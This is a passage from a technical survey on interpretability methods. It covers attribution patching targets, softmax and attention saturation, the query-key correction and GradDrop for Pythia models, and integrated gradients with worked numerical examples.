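A logit difference requires the analyst to name a right and a wrong answer, and for many tasks there is no obvious pair. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares whole distributions instead. For clean probabilities $p_i$ and patched probabilities $q_i$, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, note that it applies to any task. It also counts every departure from the original model as an error. A circuit therefore cannot gain by leaving out the components that hurt performance, although, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, the divergence also picks up variation that has nothing to do with the task.

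KL divergence works for activation patching but fails completely for ordinary attribution patching. The gradient comes from the unpatched clean run, where $q=p$ and the divergence is at its minimum. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* points out that every gradient is then the zero vector, and uses task-specific targets for this reason. The derivative with respect to a logit is

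$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_j}=q_j-p_j,$$

which is zero for every $j$ on the clean run, however confident or undecided the model is. So the cause is the choice of reference point, and saturation plays no part in it. If the clean gap between two answers is 2 and a patch reverses it to −2, the divergence is 1.52 and the gradient estimate is 0.

For a small change $\delta z$ in the logits, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\,\delta z^{\top}J\,\delta z$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the softmax. When the output is confident, this second-order term is also tiny, so adding curvature at the clean input would not fix attribution under saturation.

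In practice, the software may not return exact zeros. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* describes a rounding error in distillation, where one model learns to match another's probabilities. When the two sets of logits are equal, slight differences between the formulas for the forward and backward passes can leave a small gradient where it should be zero. Attribution patching with KL divergence uses the same arithmetic, so an analyst could be ranking components by rounding error.

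Hanna and colleagues avoid the zero gradient by taking gradients at blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, where the output differs from the clean one. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that researchers often judge a finished circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, so this version scores components by the same measure.

### The 2016 measurements on Inception

Much of the early evidence for saturation comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who studied Inception, a 22-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes. They differentiated the probability of the top class. For a photograph of a reflex camera, this probability was 0.9938, so the factor $p(1-p)$ in the gradient is 0.0062, about a fortieth of its maximum of 0.25. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it makes the whole gradient small but cannot explain why most of the highlighted pixels lay away from the camera. The wrong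 ranking must already have been present in the gradients of the logits.

Sundararajan and colleagues tested how common the flatness was by taking thirty random ImageNet images and multiplying all pixel intensities by a scale factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off in every case, even when its final value was well below 1. For most images it did so by a scale factor of about 0.2. Because the softmax squashes its output and could have caused the flattening, they also plotted the scores before the softmax. These flattened too, as did the distance between the activations of intermediate layers and their values on the full image. This led them to propose integrated gradients.

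A recurrent network, an older kind of language model, showed the same flattening when the vectors representing its input words were scaled. In one example, the flattening arose earlier in the network than the output softmax. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53. At that probability the factor $p(1-p)$ is almost at its maximum, so the softmax was highly sensitive, yet none of the gradient scores for the four preceding words was larger than 0.0054.

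Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured saturation for logits alone. They scaled 2,500 ImageNet images up from a baseline of zero and recorded the scale at which the logit of the labelled class had completed 90% of its total change. The average was 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. A flat logit curve is weaker evidence of small gradients than a saturated softmax, because it shows only that the gradient-times-input terms sum to nearly zero, and large positive and negative terms could cancel. In a saturated softmax, each derivative is itself close to zero.

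A better target helps little when the saturation is inside the network, as the two-position head shows. Suppose the head's output adds directly to the logit of the correct answer, which exceeds the only other logit by 10. With the logit difference as the target, patching the first score from 10 to 0 gives the same numbers as before, an estimate of −0.00045 and a true effect of −0.49995. With probability as the target, the estimate is about −0.00000002 and the true effect −0.000029. The first estimate is about 1,100 times too small and the second about 1,400 times. Switching from probability to logits makes the numbers larger but leaves nearly all of the relative error, which comes from the attention softmax.

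### The case for logits and the shift objection

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits for a reason unrelated to vanishing gradients. They also searched for the image that maximises a class's score, to show what the network associates with that class. A probability can rise because the other classes' logits fall, so maximising it need not produce an image that resembles the class. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less clear. Logits remain a common default. Sarpong and Commey's *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the function to explain as the score before the softmax whenever there are several classes. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classification from incomplete combinations of data such as images and text, uses the predicted class's logit specifically to avoid saturation.

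The main objection to using a single logit as the target is that each probability depends on all the logits. A feature that raises every logit equally changes no probability, but Lerma and Lucas point out that its logit gradient can be arbitrarily large. The training loss can also be computed from the correct answer's probability alone, while computing it from logits requires all of them.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, put the objection in its most general form. Take any function $g(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit:

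$$\tilde z_i(x)=z_i(x)+g(x).$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels in the softmax. The gradients of the loss stay the same too. But the gradient of logit $i$ becomes $\nabla z_i+\nabla g$, which can be anything because $g$ is arbitrary, so two classifiers with identical probabilities can have completely different logit saliency maps.

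Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered a pretrained VGG19 so that its logits changed but its probabilities did not. They summed the activations in the upper left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM computed from the logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. The heatmaps computed from probabilities did not change. Nobody could detect the alteration from the model's output probabilities, and further training would not correct it, because the shift has no effect on the loss.

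It is less clear how much this matters for untampered models. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that ordinary logit gradients look sensible because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. Gradient maps improved when training strengthened this implicit model and got worse when training weakened it. If they are right, logit gradients partly carry information about something other than how the network tells classes apart. They therefore recommend that pixel-deletion tests measure the change in probability or accuracy instead of the change in a logit.

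Adding a constant to the logits doesn't change their gradients, but it can distort the results of relevance propagation, a family of methods that divides the target's value among the inputs. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) observes that GPT-2's logit for the target token is typically around −100, and that dividing up this meaningless offset distorts the result. The paper first subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary, or uses a logit difference where the task supplies one.

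That subtraction also answers the general objection. In a logit difference,

$$\tilde z_t-\tilde z_s=(z_t+g)-(z_s+g)=z_t-z_s,$$

so $g$ disappears and its gradient with it. The same holds for a mean-centred logit and for the log-odds, and indeed for any combination of logits whose coefficients sum to zero. None of these three targets has the vanishing factor $1-p_t$ either. The argument over pre-softmax and post-softmax scores is therefore mostly an argument about single logits, and an analyst who contrasts answers can avoid both problems.

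### Which rivals to include

Wang and Wang tested whether the rivals matter in practice. In one experiment, they used a bird species classifier and images on which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. They blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as positive for this second species. On average, the second species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.41 when the map was computed from the logit, and to 0.78 when it was computed from the probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 0.46 and 0.76, though their heatmaps looked different from the original ones. The result is good evidence for including rivals, but it does not cover saturated outputs, because the selection rule excluded images on which the top species had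 a probability above 0.9.

Both teams also nudged images in the direction of various gradients. In the replication, following the gradient of the weighted contrast raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, and so did following the gradient of the difference between the target's logit and that of its strongest rival. The plain logit gradient mainly raised the logit. The result for the weighted contrast is partly true by construction, since its gradient points in the direction that raises the probability fastest. The result for the single rival is more useful, because it suggests that an ordinary logit difference captures much of the benefit when the analyst picks the right rival.

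The choice of target also changes rankings in language models. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) ranked the tokens of a prompt by their attribution to a generated token and found a rank correlation of only 0.57 between logit and log probability. The rivals' term can explain this difference. The correlation between log probability and probability was 0.47, which is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the extra factor of $p_t$ in the probability's gradient, but multiplying every token's attribution by the same positive factor cannot reorder the tokens. A method that combines gradients from several inputs could produce the difference, because $p_t$ would then vary from one input to the next. Lerma and Lucas's results fit this explanation. Of the three methods they illustrated, log probability and probability gave noticeably different heatmaps for only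 one, which combines gradients along a path.

A logit difference is also unaffected by anything that shifts both answers' logits equally. In indirect object identification, the difference between "Mary" and "John" will not reveal the components that make the model expect a name at all. An analyst who wants to include them could use the log-odds of "Mary" against the whole vocabulary. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that its own propagation method, which starts from a single logit, misses the heads that suppress the correct name. An ordinary logit gradient could still give such a head a negative score, so the omission probably comes more from the propagation rule than from the use of logits.

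Heimersheim and Nanda worry mainly about false positives. The logit difference can rise because the correct answer's logit rises or because the wrong answer's falls, and a corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly. A patch that only damages the model pushes its output towards uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and can look like a partial recovery. They recommend checking the logit or log probability of each answer separately before attributing the recovery to the patched component.

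## Saturated attention in language models and the query-key correction

In an online discussion of *attribution-based parameter decomposition*, interpretability researchers argued about how much saturated attention matters in practice. This method splits a network's weights into components that sum to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. The interpretability company Goodfire explains that the method relies on gradient-based attribution. A component that acts through a saturated softmax could therefore look unnecessary when it is essential.

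One participant argued that gradients predictably fail at a saturated softmax and so miss what a network has learned to do reliably, which is presumably among its most important structure. The other side replied that gradients had worked on the toy tasks people had tried, and that they usually agreed closely with the results of removing components one at a time. The published comparison cited as evidence came from Mamba, a language model without softmax attention, so it could not have revealed this problem. The method's developers had noticed little difference between gradients and removal, mostly in a small hand-coded model, but expected gradients to fall short in larger ones. Nobody in the exchange knew how often the failure occurs in modern language models.

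Later versions of the method measure the effect of removing components instead, and in 2026 Goodfire scaled this approach to a full language model. Measuring removal effects avoids the saturation problem, but the switch isn't evidence that saturation had been causing errors.

### The Pythia experiments

The main direct evidence comes from Kramár and colleagues, who tested four open Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each attention head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component. For each component, they copied its activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, measured the change in the log probability of the clean answer, and compared that change with the attribution patching estimate.

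In one prompt the model has to name the country Barcelona is in, and the corrupted version replaces Barcelona with Beijing. Another prompt tests indirect object identification with "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which should continue with "Jessica". In the corrupted version Ashley gives the drink, and the continuation is "Michael". The other test data are a pair of unrelated text passages, a set of 120 name prompts and a set of 100 prompts that should continue with "a" or "an".

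When the attention components of the 12-billion-parameter model were ranked by true effect and by estimated effect on the city prompts, many components with large true effects had low estimated ranks. This was especially common among queries and keys, many of which had patches that changed the attention weights substantially. Saturation would produce this pattern. A large change in attention could also cause errors without saturation, but a gradient taken on the steep part of the softmax would tend to overestimate the effect.

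Attribution patching still needed fewer forward passes than gradient-free alternatives, such as patching components in random groups, to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Saturation therefore did not make the gradient ranking useless in these models, but it did make the ranking miss particular components, and an analyst who looked only at the top of the ranking would have seen no sign of this.

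### Recomputing the attention weights

The remedy is to stop approximating the softmax. Kramár and colleagues calculate exactly how a patched query or key changes the attention weights, and use a gradient only from the weights onwards. For a query, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the query.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the keys and the attention weights $A_j$. A backward pass gives the gradient of the measured quantity $M$ on each weight.
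3. Combine the corrupted query with the clean keys and apply the softmax, which gives the patched weights $A'_j$.
4. Multiply each change in weight by its gradient and add the results:

$$\hat\Delta_q=\sum_j (A'_j-A_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_j}.$$

The gradient on an attention weight is $g\cdot v_j$, which does not vanish under saturation. Substituting it into the formula gives

$$\hat\Delta_q=g\cdot\sum_j(A'_j-A_j)\,v_j=g\cdot(o'-o),$$

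where $o'$ is the output the head would produce with the patched query and its clean keys and values. The correction thus computes the change in the head's output exactly, and leaves the gradient to estimate only what that change does to the rest of the model.

In the two-position example, the patch from 10 to 0 changes the weights from 0.99995 and 0.00005 to 0.5 and 0.5. The gradients on the weights are simply the values, 1 and 0. The corrected estimate is

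$$(0.5-0.99995)\times 1+(0.5-0.00005)\times 0=-0.49995,$$

which is the true effect. Ordinary attribution patching gave −0.00045. The correction is also exact when the patch swaps the two scores. Here the measured quantity is the head's own output, so nothing after the attention weights is nonlinear.

In the earlier example with "Mary" and "John", the correction raises the estimate for the query from almost zero to about the size of the estimate for the head's output.

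### The correction for keys

Patching a key takes more computation than patching a query because every later position can attend to the key. Patching one key changes one score in each of those positions' rows, and the softmax over each row then has to be recomputed. Doing this separately for every key in a prompt of $T$ tokens takes on the order of $T^3$ operations.

Kramár and colleagues reduce this to $T^2$ by using the fact that changing one score leaves the proportions among the other weights intact. If the score at position $t$ changes by $\Delta s_t$, the sigmoid formula gives its new weight directly:

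$$A'_t=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{A_t}{1-A_t}+\Delta s_t\right).$$

Every other weight in the row is multiplied by $(1-A'_t)/(1-A_t)$. The change in $M$ through this row is then approximately

$$\frac{A'_t-A_t}{1-A_t}\;g\cdot(v_t-o),$$

and adding this over all the rows gives the estimate for the key. Once the row's average $g\cdot o$ is known, each pair of a query and a key needs only a fixed amount of work. For all queries and keys together, the corrections take less compute than two forward passes.

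The ordinary gradient estimate for the same row is $A_t\,\Delta s_t\;g\cdot(v_t-o)$. It differs from the corrected estimate only in the factor $\Delta s_t$, and the two estimates agree when $\Delta s_t$ is small. In the two-position example, $A_t$ is 0.0000454 in both estimates, but $\Delta s_t$ is about −10 and the corrected factor is about −11,000. This difference accounts for the whole error.

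The correction multiplies a huge number by a tiny one, so rounding matters. The published pseudocode computes the large factor from the raw scores to avoid overflow, but it gets the small factor by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. In bfloat16, where a weight of 0.99995 rounds to 1, that subtraction would give zero in the two-position example, and the corrected estimate would then be zero too. For the dominant key in each row, computing the small factor as $\sum_{j\neq t}A_j\,g\cdot(v_t-v_j)$ avoids this problem because it keeps the small weights separate.

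### What remains linear

The correction covers only the queries and keys. If an earlier head or neuron influences a query, the gradient for that component still has to pass back through the saturated softmax. In the example with the two names, the correction would reveal that the query matters, but the components that identify the repeated name would still receive almost no attribution through the query.

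Kramár and colleagues outline an extension that covers this case by scoring the connections between components. For each connection into a query or key, it estimates the resulting change in the attention scores and recomputes the softmax. This takes much more computation because each upstream component produces a different change. On short prompts, it multiplies the arithmetic for these connections by about half the number of tokens, so a 100-token prompt needs about 50 times as much. The paper calculates the amount of computation required but does not test the extension.

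The correction also still treats everything after the head as linear. If the head's output affects the query of another saturated head, the gradient $g$ and the corrected estimate both miss most of that effect. This limits the correction, since in later experiments most of attribution patching's error came from computation further downstream. The correction doesn't help either when attention moves to another position that holds the same information, because the head's output doesn't change.

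### Effects that cancel

Kramár and colleagues found another cause of false negatives that doesn't require saturation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a true total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero, even though the estimate of each effect is close.

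Their remedy, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small adjustment for the component's own layer. In a model with 32 layers, if the indirect effect above runs through a single layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1 and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the final score is about 0.03. This is below the true effect of 0.1, but it can raise the component's rank enough for an exact patch to confirm it.

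On the city prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three worst-missed neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. For attention components on the same prompts, most of the improvement came from the query-key correction.

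Kramár and colleagues call the two changes together AtP*, and recommend it for single prompt pairs. For attention components averaged over many prompts, they recommend the query-key correction alone, because the cancellations tend to differ from prompt to prompt and GradDrop then adds less benefit for the extra compute it needs.

### How far the Pythia results generalise

There is good evidence for the mechanism, but only narrow evidence of how often it matters. Measuring every true effect takes a lot of compute, so many of the tests used a single prompt pair. The plot of false negatives before and after the correction covers one model and one pair. The gradient methods worked only somewhat less well on unrelated text passages, which is some evidence that they do not depend on carefully matched prompts. But all the models came from the Pythia family, and there appears to be no published replication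 of the query-key correction on newer models.

The tests also measured how components ranked, not how accurately their effects were estimated. A corrected estimate could be twice the true effect and still lead the analyst to the right component. Kramár and colleagues did not assess how common false positives are, because real patches on the highest-ranked components would expose them. Someone who builds a circuit directly from the estimates does so without this check, and these experiments provide little evidence about how accurate that circuit would be.

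The direction of the patch can also matter. On the 120 name prompts, AtP* did noticeably worse when the experiment copied clean values into the corrupted run, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation. The softmax calculation is unlikely to be the cause, because the correction can compute the new attention weights exactly in either direction. But the gradient for the rest of the model comes from a different run when the direction changes, and it may give a less accurate estimate of the patch's effect.

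They also propose a check for components that the ranking has missed. It patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of the sets that include a given component with that of the sets that don't. A statistical test on these differences gives an upper bound on the largest effect of any component outside the top of the ranking. The check uses no gradients, so saturation cannot make it miss a component. But it assumes that the effects of the components in a set roughly add up, and a tight bound can require many forward passes.

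### How concentrated attention is in current models

The correction matters only if current models have saturated heads whose attention would shift under a patch. Much of the recent work on concentrated attention concerns attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks are mostly on the first token but also often on full stops, line breaks and other tokens with little meaning.

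*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. The model placed an average of 46.7% of its attention on the first token, and 83% in one layer. These averages do not show how many rows are saturated. If every row placed 46.7% on the first token, the softmax would be near its maximum slope. If nearly half of the rows placed all their attention there and the rest placed none, the average would be the same, but the first group would be saturated. Even 83% in every row would leave the slope at 0.14, more than half its maximum.

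Average entropy, which measures how widely rows spread their attention, has a similar limitation. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) reports a mean of 1.21 for Llama-3.1-8B, rising to 2.61 without the first token. Assuming natural logarithms, these values equal the entropy of an even spread over about 3 and 14 positions. The first token therefore accounts for much of the concentration, and many heads probably spread the rest of their attention fairly widely.

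Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, come closer to counting saturated heads. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, they identify "rigid" heads, whose entropy stays below 0.00001 throughout an input. With two positions, entropy that low would require a score gap of about 14, compared with 10 in the worked example. A head could be rigid on one text and not on another, so a fixed list of saturated heads would be unreliable.

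However, these numbers probably overstate the concentration. To save compute, Xu and colleagues summarised each segment of text by the largest and smallest entries of its queries and keys, then computed attention between the summaries instead of measuring the real attention rows. Taking extremes tends to produce larger scores, and their published algorithm also omits the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The result suggests that near-deterministic heads exist, but it can't be used to estimate reliably how many there are.

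A head that attends almost entirely to a sink is often close to inactive. Cunningham and Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight explained only about 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution to an attention layer's output, compared with 45% for other tokens. The first token's value vector is small and tends to point against the others. Shrinking this vector made the model's predictions worse, so it still has a function, but high attention to the first token doesn't mean the head is copying anything meaningful.

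Gradients can miss an important query in this situation. Suppose the first position in the two-position head is a sink with a value of 0, and the second holds useful information with a value of 1. With scores of 10 and 0, the output is 0.00005. If a patched query lowers the first score to 0, the output rises to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.00045. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) take up this point from the Pythia work and note that a position with a small weight $\alpha$ needs a score change of about $\log(1/\alpha)$ to receive substantial attention, which is about 10 for a weight of 0.00005.

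Newer architectures may have fewer saturated rows. Rizwan and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% by adding a gate that lets a head output nothing. In Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, 69 of 93 layers use a form of linear attention without a softmax over positions, and the other 24 have gates. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect of gating in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters. Gates can also saturate. The gate Rizwan and colleagues describe is a sigmoid, so its gradient is close to zero when it is nearly closed, even if a patch would open it. Recomputing the gate exactly, as the query-key correction does for the softmax, would correct the error at that step.

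Some evidence also suggests that changes in attention account for a limited part of typical patching effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced a model's whole internal state at chosen positions, then repeated the patch while holding all later attention weights fixed. The patches kept 0.90 of their effect. Most of the effect in these tasks therefore came from changing the information that heads copied, which saturation does not hide from gradients. The figure is an average over whole-state patches and could be quite different for a single query in a task that depends on choosing the right position.

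These measurements don't establish how often a patch moves a saturated head in a current model, but recomputing $A'_j-A_j$ can show whether it does for a particular prompt pair. If the attention weights change substantially while the ordinary gradient predicts almost no change, the head's saturation matters for that comparison. The small gradient is correct if the actual and predicted changes are both close to zero.

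## Integrated gradients: adding up gradients along a path

The query-key correction works because software can recompute the softmax from its formula, whereas integrated gradients applies to any differentiable network. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over many points on a path from a baseline to the input, so a steep stretch anywhere on the path counts towards the attribution.

### The formula and why the attributions add up

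Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution to input $x_i$ as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where $F$ is the output to explain, $\bar x$ is the baseline, and $\alpha$ runs along a straight line from the baseline (0) to the input (1). This is gradient times input with one change: the average gradient along the line replaces the gradient at the input.

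The attributions sum to the change in the output. To prove this, write the output along the line as $g(\alpha)=F(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))$. As $\alpha$ grows, each input moves at the constant rate $x_i-\bar x_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big).$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of $g'$ is the change in $g$:

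$$F(x)-F(\bar x)=\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sum_i\mathrm{IG}_i(x).$$

This property is called completeness. Gradient times input has it on linear models but not in general. Completeness also explains why integrated gradients can handle saturation. If the output differs between the baseline and the input, the slope cannot be zero everywhere along the line between them. A path from an unsaturated baseline starts in the steep region, and a path between two flat regions with different outputs has to pass through a region where the output changes.

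Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input attributes nothing to $x$, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients averages the slope along that path, which is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of ½ by the change of 2 in $x$ gives 1, the whole difference in output. In cases like this, where the input and baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, their *sensitivity* axiom requires that feature to receive a nonzero attribution. Completeness implies sensitivity, because the single differing feature has to account for the entire change.

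Sundararajan and colleagues (2016) also examined Inception's gradients at each brightness level separately. In the reflex camera photograph, the pixels with the largest gradients lay on the camera while the image was still dark. The area above the camera gained importance only at higher brightness, where all the gradients were close to zero. The average therefore mostly reflects the dark images, on which the score was still rising. In a test on 150 images, they blacked out up to 5,000 pixels in order of importance. The score fell further when the pixels were ranked by integrated gradients than when they were ranked by the plain gradient. They cautioned that a score can also fall because a partly blacked-out image is unlike anything in the training data.

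### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method based on its formal properties because they could not find a test that distinguished a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. Besides sensitivity, they require *implementation invariance*, which means that two networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Integrated gradients has this property because the gradients depend only on the function.

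Any smooth path from the baseline to the input gives a complete method. The straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a forum post about attribution between hidden layers, gives another argument for it. A hidden layer's activations form a vector, and the axes used to describe it are often arbitrary. If an analyst rotates the axes so that one lies along the vector, that axis should receive all the attribution. Among path methods, only the straight line guarantees this.

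However, an attribution can satisfy these axioms without equaling a counterfactual effect. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=3$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs. Because $x_1$ is the smaller input all along the path, integrated gradients attributes the full change of 1 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$. But resetting either input to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. These two counterfactual effects add up to 2, while the output changes by 1, so attributions that satisfy completeness cannot equal both effects.

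A commenter on the Apollo Research post rejected completeness for attribution in general, and a reply defended it as a way to keep attributions bounded. The example of the minimum supports the commenter if the goal is to predict what a patch will do. Completeness is more useful for dividing a known total among its causes.

The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use. Apollo Research considered zero and the average activation over a dataset, and found that both can be inconsistent between layers. For instance, a sigmoid turns an input of 0 into an output of 0.5, so the layers before and after it cannot both have a baseline of zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on such choices and that studies should report them. In patching experiments, the corrupted prompt provides the baseline, which at least ties the attribution to a specific comparison.

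### How many steps the two-position example needs

In the two-position head, the path takes the first score from its corrupted value of 0 to its clean value of 10. The output is the sigmoid of that score, so the integral is

$$10\int_0^1\sigma'(10\alpha)\,d\alpha=\sigma(10)-\sigma(0)=0.99995-0.5=0.49995.$$

This is the true effect, with a positive sign because the path runs from the corrupted value to the clean one. The gradient at 10 alone gave 0.00045.

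In a real network, software has to approximate the integral by sampling the gradient at a limited number of points, and each point takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into $m$ equal segments and use the gradient at the end of each:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-\bar x_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\Big(\bar x+\frac km(x-\bar x)\Big).$$

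With one segment, this is ordinary gradient times input. With five segments, the estimate depends heavily on where in each segment the software takes the gradient:

| Rule | Scores sampled | Estimate (true effect 0.49995) |
|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.251 |
| Left endpoints | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0.751 |
| Midpoints | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.499 |
| Trapezoidal (average of left and right) | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.501 |

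The slope falls from 0.25 to 0.105 within the first segment. Right endpoints use the lowest slope in every segment and left endpoints use the highest. The resulting error is about $1.25/m$ for $m$ steps, so right endpoints need about 50 steps to come within 5% of the true effect and 250 to come within 1%. Midpoints require no more gradients than endpoints, and *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that their error shrinks as $1/m^2$ for smooth functions.

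Another option is to space the points unevenly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate error bound and chooses the sample points to minimise it. Each segment contributes to the bound in proportion to its squared length and to how fast the gradient changes there. In the two-position example, moving the five right endpoints to 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 10 improves the estimate from 0.251 to 0.356.

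No rule is reliable if the points are too far apart. If the clean score were 50 instead of 10, the first of five midpoints would be at 5, where the curve is already nearly flat, and the estimate would be 0.066. For the patch that swaps the two scores, the gap runs from −10 to 10, and the curve is steepest in the middle. The true change is 0.9999, but five midpoints give 1.144 because one of them falls exactly on the steepest point, and five right endpoints give 0.860. With ten steps, midpoints give 0.998 and right endpoints give 1.002.

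Completeness lets us check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum of the attributions with the actual difference in output and adding steps if they disagree. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the disagreement equals the numerical error in the integral of the total slope. For the two-position head with five right endpoints, the check would show that half of the change is missing.

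The check covers only the total, so errors in individual attributions can cancel out. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) divides a change in output among the routes through an image network and tests from 8 to 512 steps. At 8 steps, the overall error was already below 1% of the output difference, but for 179 images every route had a contribution of exactly zero. At 16 steps, this was still true for 38 images. The drop suggests that the sample points had missed the part of the line where those routes were active.

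### Networks whose workings are known

An attribution is hard to check when nobody knows how the network reaches its answer. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by setting the weights of small LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory. The updates pass through sigmoids and tanh, a similar S-shaped function, and both saturate in the same way as a softmax over two scores.

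One of Hao's tasks is to decide whether a string contains any of the letter pairs "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc" in order, with other letters allowed in between. In "accb", the answer depends on the "a" and the "b". One network solves the task by counting letters, and each count has size $\tanh(u)$, where the experimenter sets $u$. Raising $u$ saturates the network without changing its answers. At $u=8$, gradient times input was zero for every letter, but integrated gradients still produced nonzero attributions at $u=64$.

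Those attributions were not necessarily correct, though. As $u$ increased, credit moved from the "a" to the "b", although the network needs both. The size of a count differs by less than 0.001 between networks with $u$ set to 8, 16 and 64, yet integrated gradients gave visibly different results for them. The networks behave almost identically on real strings, in which every letter is fully present. But the path from a baseline of zero passes through fractions of letters, and $\tanh(u\alpha)$ rises much earlier along that path when $u$ is large.

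Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from a string repeatedly, recomputing the attributions each time, until no target sequence remained. The better the attributions, the less of the string has to go. On average, over 100 strings, this took the following shares:

| Method | Counting network | State-based network |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
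| Setting each letter to zero | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did hardly better than random on the state-based network, which solves the same task by tracking which of a few states the string has reached.

Integrated gradients failed completely on a fourth network, which predicts the next closing bracket. All its attributions were zero, like those of the other gradient methods. With exact integration, they could not all be zero where the output differs from its baseline value, so the sample points probably missed the change. The network multiplies its inputs by very large weights before a tanh, which confines the whole transition to a tiny part of the path. A completeness check would have revealed the problem. Hao's networks are deliberately extreme,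 so they show how integrated gradients can fail but not how often it fails in trained models.

### EAP-IG: a path between two prompts

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) applies attribution patching to the connections between components. Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients and called the result EAP-IG. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$(a_u'-a_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_vL\Big(x'+\frac km(x-x')\Big).$$

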